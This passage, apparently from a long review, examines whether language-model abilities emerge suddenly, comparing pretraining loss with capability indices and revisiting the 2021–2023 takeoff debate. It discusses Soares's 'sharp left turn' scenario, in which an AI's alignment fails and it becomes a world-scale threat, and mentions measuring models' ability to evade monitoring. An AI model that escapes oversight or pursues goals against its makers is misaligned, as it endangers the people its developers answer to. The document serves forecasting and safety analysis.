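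Anthropic's curve partly supports gw's account. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with figures going back to the first Claude model in 2023. According to Techkoll, METR's updated analysis found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as one would expect if much of OpenAI's bend came from its own delay. But a delay at OpenAI wouldn't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, so something more general may have happened too. Each company measured loss on its own code, so the shapes of the curves can be compared but not their levels.

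### Doubts about the measurements

Part of the bend could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage takes 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 270. If a new tokenizer covers the same passage in 280 tokens, and the model predicts the passage as well as before, its loss per token rises to 0.96. A change like this could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the flat part of OpenAI's curve look flatter. It couldn't by itself explain why the loss fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

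Another weakness is the small amount of test data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Easy or hard passages in the shared test affect every model, but a small sample may still suit some models better than others.

The choice of code as test material has also drawn criticism. Developers have emphasized code more in training recent models, so loss on code might fall much faster than loss on other text. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixes were strongly correlated. The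 choice of code therefore seems less important, though OpenAI's training data may have changed in ways that the open models' data did not.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Comparing loss with ability requires a measure of ability that works for both weak and strong models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into a single scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places test-takers and tests on the same scale. In its usual form, a model with capability C should score

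σ(a · (C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve and a sets its steepness. Because the formula connects the benchmarks, a model needn't take all of them to get a score.

Particular abilities can arrive unevenly even when the index rises steadily. If a · (C − D) rises from −3 to 0 to 3 over three generations, the score on that benchmark rises from 5 to 50 to 95 per cent.

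Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Kaplan listed its scores next to the losses of four OpenAI models. The last column adds the scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

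o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, though their losses are nearly the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3 but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's own models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

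These comparisons show that a model's overall ability can't be inferred from its pretraining loss alone, but they don't show that loss is unimportant. Of the four OpenAI models, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 lack long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores about nine or ten points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning improves results without lowering the loss.

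Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress. He used the base model's log-perplexity (adjusted for differences between tokenizers) and the finished model's release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Together, these two measures explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a given log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so progress at fixed loss was about 52 per cent as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier.

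The 6.9 points describe all 19 models and the 13.3 only the leaders, so comparing them does not establish that pretraining supplied the other half. Release date also reflects everything apart from the loss that changed over time, including reinforcement learning and the amount of computation models use when answering. The estimate changed more when Ivanov looked at a single developer's models, though 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error. He is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. If it does, capping perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

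### Why the indices did not bend with the loss

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis of the whole period, Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. The index accelerated while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

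An industry-wide trend can also hide changes at individual companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores showed nothing similar until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic did so when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. On this view, the second speed-up was a later repeat of OpenAI's at Anthropic, and it needn't mean that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

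In 2026 the opposite mismatch appeared, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index, and that three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. Base-model loss measures only the first, while benchmark scores depend on both, because models can write as much as they need. If OpenAI's models gained mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, their scores could have risen at much the same rate throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than its reports.

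Epoch AI's scores fit the idea reasonably well. OpenAI's models gained 27 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while the loss barely changed. They gained nearly eight more from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That is about 13 points a year, close to the earlier frontier trend, even though the loss was now falling faster.

But this requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other sped up. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 suggests how much it would have had to slow. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and scores 8.8 points higher on ECI. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would by itself add almost 50 points a year. The ratio is probably too high, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months later and must have benefited from better post-training as well. But even a third of that ratio would account for all the growth in the index, leaving none to attribute to reinforcement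 learning.

The index may also be losing sensitivity. METR's capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes "and are getting harder to measure" in its title. If the strongest models get nearly everything right on most of the available benchmarks, further gains will hardly show. The spacing of the scale also depends on the statistical model, so a straight line on ECI is weaker evidence of steady progress than a straight line in a physical quantity such as speed.

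The most recent scores may be the start of a break in the trend. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and it later found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini, the first model in Epoch AI's reasoning trend, would have reached about 167 by then, so both models are about half a year ahead of it. Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2. Loss and ability moved together in that case, but a few points above a noisy line do not establish a new trend.

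### Claude Mythos Preview

A general index can miss a jump in one skill. The most prominent recent candidate for such a jump is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organizations because it was so good at attacking software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

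This meets at most half of Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. The definition requires that weaker models lack the ability, but a model can be seven months ahead of trend only if earlier models already had the ability to some degree. The definition also requires that the ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from earlier models. This part fits better, because extrapolation would have predicted this level of skill about seven months later. Seven months is short compared with the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, but it could be a long time for people who have to repair software before attackers get similar tools.

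Barak would also expect steady improvement to produce a steep rise in a task like exploiting a flaw, because an attack usually takes several steps and fails if any of them fails. A model may therefore become much better at completing attacks without improving as much at any single step, which could be why the gain was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

Mythos Preview also stood out on the general index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its ECI score, estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The jump looks smaller against the whole industry, because much of it brought Anthropic level with a competitor. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released for general use in June, scored 162.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 in April. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker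 model, so its score may understate what Mythos could do.

It also matters whether Mythos was a single step or the start of faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) drew several versions of METR's graph of Anthropic's index, which includes unreleased models. METR's analysis weighs against a jump followed by a return to the old pace. dprkay thinks that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well. Such fits are fragile because METR could publish very little of the underlying data and dprkay had to guess which anonymous model belonged to the Mythos family. If Anthropic moved to a larger class of model, as dprkay assumes, one would expect a step anyway, just as comparisons between PaLM's widely spaced sizes produced jumps.

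### Predicting which abilities come at which loss

In Pachocki's list, better prediction comes with more impressive abilities at every level. This pattern resembles the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found for exams, but the abilities in the list matter much more. The pattern also supports using loss to track progress, since loss, as Lorica notes, has stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

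However, the list was drawn up afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on its vertical axis. This seems right for the abilities in the list. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's pass rate on a programming test before the model finished training, but that was a narrow forecast about a test that smaller models could already partly pass. Nobody seems to have predicted that models would start solving open mathematical problems at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The remark is a little unfair to outsiders, who couldn't have made such a forecast without knowing OpenAI's losses, but OpenAI's own researchers knew them.

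Loss and ability both improved over these years, so a list made in hindsight could also easily match some notable ability to each level of loss. Post-training changed between the levels as well. Pachocki associates step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4's loss of 0.91, but OpenAI didn't release o1, which had almost the same loss, until late 2024. Mowshowitz also reads GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as similar in loss, though they are 21 points apart on ECI. Developers may be able to infer from the loss what pretraining has made possible, but not when someone will find the training method that brings it out.

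Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, because he published it before releasing any model at that level. But it would be hard to prove wrong, because he doesn't say which transformative abilities he expects and believes that people don't yet have tests for some of them. A forecast that named a task, a success rate and a method of post-training would be a much better test of whether loss can give advance warning.

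Kaplan wants to track other measures alongside loss, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would capture gains from reinforcement learning that don't show up in the loss. Developers can change the loss through their choice of training data or test format, but would find it harder to satisfy the other measures that way. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable it is otherwise.

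## How both sides of the takeoff debate used emergence, 2022 to 2024

In 2026, Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. He and others had made the same complaint about GPT-3 in late 2021, during a long public debate with Christiano about takeoff and before Wei and colleagues published their catalogue of emergent abilities.

### Whether GPT-3 was on trend

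*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarizes the debate, reports that Yudkowsky thought the GPT models' arrival was surprisingly sudden. Matthew Barnett, a reader who joined in, responded with a graph of perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard set of texts for testing language models. On this measure, the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend. Barnett estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of ordinary progress, far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

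Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, replied that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity". One reason was that the trend had continued, which surprised the many people who had expected that simply making models larger would stop working. Gwern sees progress as a stack of S-curves and thinks it stops if the next curve doesn't arrive. The essay grants this but points out that it doesn't refute Christiano's position that progress is gradual and predictable.

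Gwern also argued from emergence, since GPT-3 had abilities that nobody had predicted and that were not visible in the perplexity trend. Gwern wrote that nothing about a loss of 0.80 bits per character explains why a model should be useful there and largely useless at 0.90. Gwern suspected that the smooth loss curve was the average of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, an idea that Michaud and colleagues later turned into their quantization model.

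Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern. He accused gradualists of a shell game, in which they point to a smooth line and then assume that the abilities people care about will develop just as smoothly. He argued that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know where on the line each ability appears, but nobody has done that. The essay illustrates his view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

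Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and said Yudkowsky should propose a better measure if he thought those were the wrong ones. Barnett added that researchers do study how perplexity relates to particular tasks. In Google's work on a chatbot, for example, human ratings of its replies had improved almost linearly as perplexity fell. He conceded that arithmetic might be an exception. Another participant replied that developers increase model size in large steps, so a single step can carry a model halfway up an S-curve, as had happened with GPT-3's arithmetic.

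Barnett's graph supports continuous progress only if perplexity is a proxy for whatever would matter in a takeoff, which was the point in dispute. Gwern took the absence of forecasts as a sign that nobody could make them, but hardly anyone had tried. OpenAI did not publish its forecast of GPT-4's coding score until 2023. Even a complete failure to forecast an ability would not establish a discontinuity, because an ability can surprise everyone without being many years ahead of its trend.

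The debate moved some readers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about 4 per cent, to 69 per cent. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7. But the debate also covered evolution, nuclear weapons and self-improving AI, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the discussion of GPT-3. Christiano and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other. They needed another three months to find a question on which their forecasts differed, which was when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

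### Steinhardt's case against extrapolation

In January 2022, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts named after Anderson's essay. The main post for this debate, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022), uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. According to CSET, Wei and colleagues drew on this post for their definition of emergence.

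Steinhardt gives four main examples from the history of AI. The first is cheaper storage, which made it practical to learn from data. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. The second is that faster computers and larger datasets then made deep neural networks work better than simpler methods. The third is few-shot learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3. He cites GPT-3's translation score, which rose from 5 to 25 BLEU as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. The fourth is the grokking experiments of Power and colleagues.

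He dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. The gaps shrink from 20 years to five to one, and he concludes that trends will break more and more often. Extrapolation would then be a self-defeating way to predict the future, because the tendency of trends to break is itself one of the trends to extrapolate.

Steinhardt's argument depends on treating the four events as the same kind of thing. Machine learning replaced older methods across the 1980s and 1990s, as storage prices fell, while grokking happened in small networks within a single training run. He counts all four as phase transitions, although the shift to machine learning fits his broader category much better. Recent surprises are also easier to remember than old ones, a bias he acknowledges in a footnote. He still expects a more careful list to show the same pattern and offers to bet on further transitions.

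His own forecasting contests suggest the opposite, at least for benchmarks. CSET reports that forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would score on certain tests a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. If trends were breaking more and more often, forecasting should have become harder, though two rounds are too few to be conclusive.

Steinhardt's conclusion is about method, and he doesn't claim that takeoff will be sudden. He thinks most machine-learning researchers base about 95 per cent of their predictions on data and 5 per cent on philosophical argument, and he recommends a more even split. When one reader objected that all his evidence for qualitative change came from data, Steinhardt replied that he didn't think either approach was superior.

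### O'Gara on Wei and colleagues

Aidan O'Gara, who posts on LessWrong as aog, had argued that intelligence is not one coherent thing, and that AI therefore won't suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence and cause a hard takeoff. He recommended Wei and colleagues' paper to the forum even though it seemed to count against this view. He wrote that the paper did not entirely resolve the debate but was strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. A commenter thanked him for sharing his "updated view".

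O'Gara may have conceded more than he needed to. In Wei and colleagues' data, different tasks jumped at different amounts of compute, and the same task jumped at different points in different model families. That is roughly what one would expect if intelligence were a collection of separate skills. A jump in arithmetic at one size and in word meanings at another is evidence that abilities can appear unexpectedly, but it supports a single threshold only if something links the jumps. In-context learning may be that link, since Lu and colleagues later traced many of these abilities to it, but Wei and colleagues' data don't show one.

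### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much stronger claim in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that some AI system will start to generalize so well beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and becomes a threat to the whole world more or less by itself. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and he expects the system's alignment (the match between its goals and what its makers want) to fail at the same moment.

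Soares thinks capabilities will generalize because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and these lessons have a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies countless facts about counting apples. He thinks a system trained far enough will learn to think this way. But accurate thinking can serve almost any goal, and he sees nothing comparable that would lead the system to adopt its makers' goals.

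Soares's evidence that the change will be sharp comes from human evolution. After a very long period of natural selection, one species built machines that abruptly raised the maximum airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. Evolution had selected humans' ancestors for passing on their genes, but humans used their new abilities to invent condoms. Soares does not use scaling graphs. He also says he isn't talking about AI that repeatedly improves itself, although that is one way such a change could happen.

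The whole inference about speed rests on a single case and on the assumption that training a network resembles natural selection in the ways that matter. Christiano had already disputed that assumption in his debate with Yudkowsky. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in those abilities. He expected AI companies, which aim directly at usefulness, to pick up such gains early. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but doubted that it guaranteed a long period of nearly human AI. Soares mentions the objection that natural selection "wasn't optimizing very intelligently" and declines to argue further.

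Emergent abilities arrived separately, whereas Soares expects one system to master many fields at about the same time, so they support his view less than they might seem to. Researchers who later broke his argument into parts treated suddenness as an optional addition to it. They suggested that a sudden jump could happen if one missing skill were holding back many others. This mechanism resembles the theories in which skills have prerequisites. It is the most plausible route from emergence to a sharp left turn, but experiments have shown it only in small networks and on artificial tasks.

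Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn perhaps could too, though he can't specify those levels in advance. He admits that his model inconveniently implies that most sceptics will stay sceptical until it is too late. Later arguments were much the same, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, still discusses a revised version of the evolutionary analogy.

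### How people received the metric-artifact critique

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments and warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". More than a thousand technology leaders signed it, according to Stanford HAI. In a May article on Schaeffer and colleagues' preprint, Stanford HAI suggested that people could perhaps set this particular concern aside, and wrote in a heading that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable".

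This assumes that people will find the right smooth measure in advance, which the experiments did not test. The article also switches between meanings of emergence. It quotes Schaeffer as saying that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", which is emergence in Anderson's sense, but his experiments tested whether scores jump. Soares's argument never depended on those scores, so the critique could not have refuted it. The article might lead a reader to think it had, because it says that people sometimes call emergent properties "sharp left turns".

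The critique also did not contradict what Yudkowsky had said about GPT-3. He had already allowed that smooth trends might underlie abilities that seem to jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues found some of those trends. Their finding counts against the view that the models themselves change abruptly, which Yudkowsky holds about the most important steps in AI, but it did not resolve his complaint about forecasting.

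The same argument resumed on LessWrong when Barnett, who had posted the Penn Treebank graph in 2021, shared the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues there on 2 May 2023. One reader replied that his own reaction was close to Gwern's and Yudkowsky's. He didn't know at what perplexity a model could refactor a codebase by itself, develop a new pathogen or meaningfully improve its own training, so he could learn little from a smooth curve about the abilities that mattered to him.

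A defender of the paper answered that anyone with a good benchmark for hacking could adjust the score in the right way and predict roughly how large a model must be to reach a given level. This assumed that a good benchmark could exist. The sceptic said that he had never seen a benchmark work this way, and that those he had seen either weren't smooth or stopped tracking the real task at an unexpected time. He hadn't documented these cases, and when asked for examples he gave only rough ones from memory.

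Another commenter objected to the choice of metrics. He argued that anyone can find a transformation that straightens a curve after seeing it, but people had picked accuracy before they knew how models would scale. A defender replied that partial credit is natural, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing smooth progress on most benchmarks. But Schaeffer and others later found that the Brier score on individual multiple-choice questions often tracked compute poorly, so smoothness alone would not have been enough.

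A reader who worried about AI deceiving people used the paper more cautiously, as a reason to look for continuous measures of dangerous abilities. An AI that can do 90 per cent of the work of designing a pathogen might be harmless, while one that can do all of it might be catastrophic. A test that measured partial ability would give some warning. This argument assumes only that such measures are worth looking for.

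Few people in these discussions reported changing their minds. In a much later comment on the same thread, one person who had done so attributed most emergent abilities to people underestimating how much the training data contained. That explanation may fit some benchmarks, but it doesn't fit GPT-3's ability to add, because OpenAI found very few of the test problems in the model's training data.

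Accounts for a wider audience were often less careful. CSET criticizes the television programme *60 Minutes* for saying that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills", which was never part of any scientific definition of emergence. The science committee of the US House of Representatives erred in the other direction when it wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked Wei and colleagues' paper, a stronger claim than Schaeffer and colleagues made. Quanta Magazine wrote in 2024 that these abilities develop gradually and predictably, "depending on how you measure them". With that qualification, "gradually" is accurate, but for the most part researchers could not yet predict the abilities.

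### Unexpected capabilities as a reason to regulate

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the most developed policy argument from emergence, proposing rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its 24 contributors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They reproduced Wei and colleagues' graphs to support what they called the "unexpected capabilities problem". They argued that overall performance improves smoothly with scale but a particular ability can improve suddenly, so a developer may build a dangerous model without knowing it. They concluded that regulators should oversee development as well as use, because rules that cover only the use of AI in risky settings such as power grids would come too late.

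The paper appeared about two months after the critique and responds to it in an appendix. Anderljung and colleagues borrow two points from Wei. The first is that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, as when people ask whether a self-driving car crashes. The second is that even if a smooth substitute exists, people may not know in advance which one to use. For example, a wrong answer in mathematics could get partial credit for being numerically close or for containing only one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and these two scoring methods could produce different forecasts.

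They also raise two problems that would remain even if abilities improved smoothly with model size. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, for example by asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to other software. The paper gives no argument that dangerous abilities will behave like the tasks in the graphs, which included modular arithmetic and unscrambling words.

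Some of the proposed remedies don't fit the diagnosis well. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, and that standards could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe. A limit of three times the compute would have allowed GPT-3's jump from 12 to 56 per cent on two-digit addition, which took less than twice the compute. The limit would still have helped with three-digit addition, because the largest model used about 13 times as much compute as the one before, and OpenAI would have had to train and test at least two models in between. Smaller steps give people more chances to notice a change, but they keep each change small only if ability grows fairly smoothly with compute.

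The paper also discusses applying the rules to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. Because better algorithms would let developers get more ability from the same compute, it suggests lowering the threshold over time. According to Anthropic's chief architect, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, so a fixed threshold would have exempted them.

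CSET's explainer for policymakers relies less on the jumps being real. It accepts that smooth metrics could help predict sudden gains, but says they are hard to devise in advance for complicated tasks. Its example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without access to a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. Predicting how large a model must be before it does help would require a simple, continuous measure, and there is no obvious candidate. Even testing the finished model was slow, since designing and running such trials took almost a year from GPT-4's release.

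CSET concludes from this that unpredictable gains in dangerous abilities could leave too little time to respond, and that governments need more research into prediction and measurement. The argument works whether an ability jumps or climbs steadily on a measure nobody was tracking, so the dispute over metrics does little to weaken it. But it assumes that governments and developers would use a warning if they got one.

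## From a jump on a scaling curve to a claim about takeoff

Suppose that some of the jumps are real, meaning that a larger model can do something a smaller one can't, and the difference remains abrupt under any metric. Inferring a discontinuous takeoff from such a jump still requires four further conditions. The jump must be sudden in calendar time as well as in scale. It must reflect a gain in general capability rather than in a single task. It must equal many years of earlier progress. Finally, the ability must change the course of AI development, which a sudden gain at unscrambling words would not do.

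### From compute to calendar time

A graph of scores against training compute has no dates on it. How long a jump lasts depends on how fast developers add compute:

years = ln(F) / ln(g)

Here F is the factor by which compute rises during the jump, and g is its yearly growth factor. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, a jump spread over a tenfold rise in compute lasts about a year and a half. If compute only triples each year, the jump lasts about two years. GPT-3's climb from 12 to 56 per cent on two-digit addition took 1.9 times as much compute, or about five months of growth at the 4.5-fold rate. Better algorithms shorten all these times. If they also tripled the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year, a tenfold rise in effective compute would take less than eleven months.

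Loss can be converted to time in the same way. Pachocki associates solving open mathematical problems with a log-perplexity of 0.76 and expects further abilities at around 0.69, which is 0.07 lower. A fall of 0.07 takes about 3.2 years at the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for OpenAI before 2026, and about five months at OpenAI's 2026 pace. An ability that developed over that range would look the same on a graph against loss at either pace, but people would have seven times as long to notice it at the slower one.

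A jump in time can also happen without any jump on the scaling curve. If a company waited and then used a thousand times as much compute in its next training run, it would deliver 4.6 years of compute growth in one release, and the new model's loss could still be exactly what the scaling law predicted. gw describes a milder case, in which a backlog of research and compute arrived together in OpenAI's 2026 models.

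Whether outsiders see a single jump or a faster trend depends partly on which models they know about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR report that found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with an unchanged pace otherwise, but notes that someone who had seen only the public models could argue for that reading.

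### From one task to general capability

People found most of the famous jumps by searching through hundreds of tasks. Suppose each of 200 tasks jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at one of ten model generations, chosen at random. About 20 tasks jump in each generation, enough for a paper full of striking graphs, but the average score rises by only about ten points a generation, usually give or take two. If 100 of the tasks depended on the same skill, the average would rise by at least 50 points when models acquired that skill. Averaging over many tasks is therefore a reasonable way to check whether separate jumps have a common cause.

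The closest thing to a general change at the frontier was the 2024 speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which came as developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled humans take) that a model completes half the time, also sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of work. The change therefore did not appear on every test, and where it did, progress became faster without a sudden jump.

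### Capability has no natural vertical axis

Averaging also requires a scale, and some critics argued in 2026 that AI capability doesn't have one. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A model that solves one open mathematical problem in ten might be nearly as valuable as one that solves them all, but a surgical robot that succeeds nine times in ten is useless. Equal gains in score may therefore not be equal gains in anything people care about, and a curve that looks smooth on one scale may look abrupt on another.

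Time horizons illustrate the problem. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. In minutes, that step was larger than all the progress before it, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5.

The ECI has a similar ambiguity. Its formula says that a model of capability C should score σ(a · (C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D. Now define K as *e*<sup>C</sup> and H as *e*<sup>D</sup>. Then

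σ(a · (C − D)) = K^a / (K^a + H^a)

The two versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so benchmark results cannot show which is the right measure of capability. But if C rises in a straight line, K grows exponentially.

The choice of tests can also change the shape of the curve. The critics suggest that the 2024 speed-up may be partly an artifact, because many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared just as reasoning models did. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will look faster once those tests dominate. Similar changes in the mix of tasks could have affected both the ECI and time horizons, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. We would expect a steady pace of improvement on WeirdML under either this explanation or Epoch AI's, so that result doesn't settle which is right.

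Changing the measurement scale cannot change which of two models is better, and no continuous change of scale can turn an instantaneous leap into a gradual rise. But the takeoff dispute is about steps that are large compared with an earlier trend, and how large those steps look does depend on the scale.

### Counting years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress, which seems to avoid this problem because a year is the same length on every scale. Let g(t) be the earlier trend, and suppose that a new model reaches level Y at time t₀. The discontinuity is

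g⁻¹(Y) − t₀

where g⁻¹(Y) is the date on which the trend would have reached Y. If someone stretches the vertical axis, the trend and the new point move together, and the date stays the same.

However, a record-breaking model is above all the earlier data, so someone has to decide how to extend the trend, and a line that is straight on one axis is curved on another. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how much this can matter. The table treats each 4.5-fold rise in compute as one year. It shows how far the largest model, which scored 80.4 per cent, was ahead of a straight line through the scores of the smallest model (0.15 per cent) and the 6.7-billion-parameter model (0.9 per cent).

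| Vertical axis | Years of earlier progress gained after the 6.7-billion model | Years that the added compute represents | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 279 | 2.2 | 277 years |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 6.6 | 2.2 | 4.4 years |
| Log-odds of a correct answer | 8.9 | 2.2 | 6.8 years |

The jump is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards on the first axis, but on the other two it falls short of the ten years required for even a substantial one. The data from before the jump are too weak to rule out many ways of drawing the trend, because the two models that define the line differ by only 15 correct answers out of 2,000.

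Counting years is therefore an improvement, but it works well only when the earlier trend is long and clear. Another option is to measure how long competitors take to match a new model, which requires a ranking but no scale. However, this measures the leader's advantage over competitors, which may be short-lived because they copied the leader.

The best score on the ECI has risen in small steps. In Epoch AI's scores for 2022 to 2025, the largest step was in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 raised the record from 110.0 to 118.6. If progress at the time was about 7 points a year, half the later rate, GPT-3.5 was a little over a year ahead of trend. This estimate is uncertain because the confidence interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122.

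At the later rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would put a model 140 points above trend. The difference between LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2 is only about 83 points. The index probably couldn't measure a 140-point jump, because a model with full marks on every benchmark has no definite place on the scale. The index's record is good evidence against large jumps so far, but people would need harder tests to measure one.

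### Surprise without a jump, and a jump without surprise

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when it can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, so their evidence is mainly about how surprising a change is. Whether a change is a discontinuity depends on its size, and a large jump can be predictable while a small one is a surprise.

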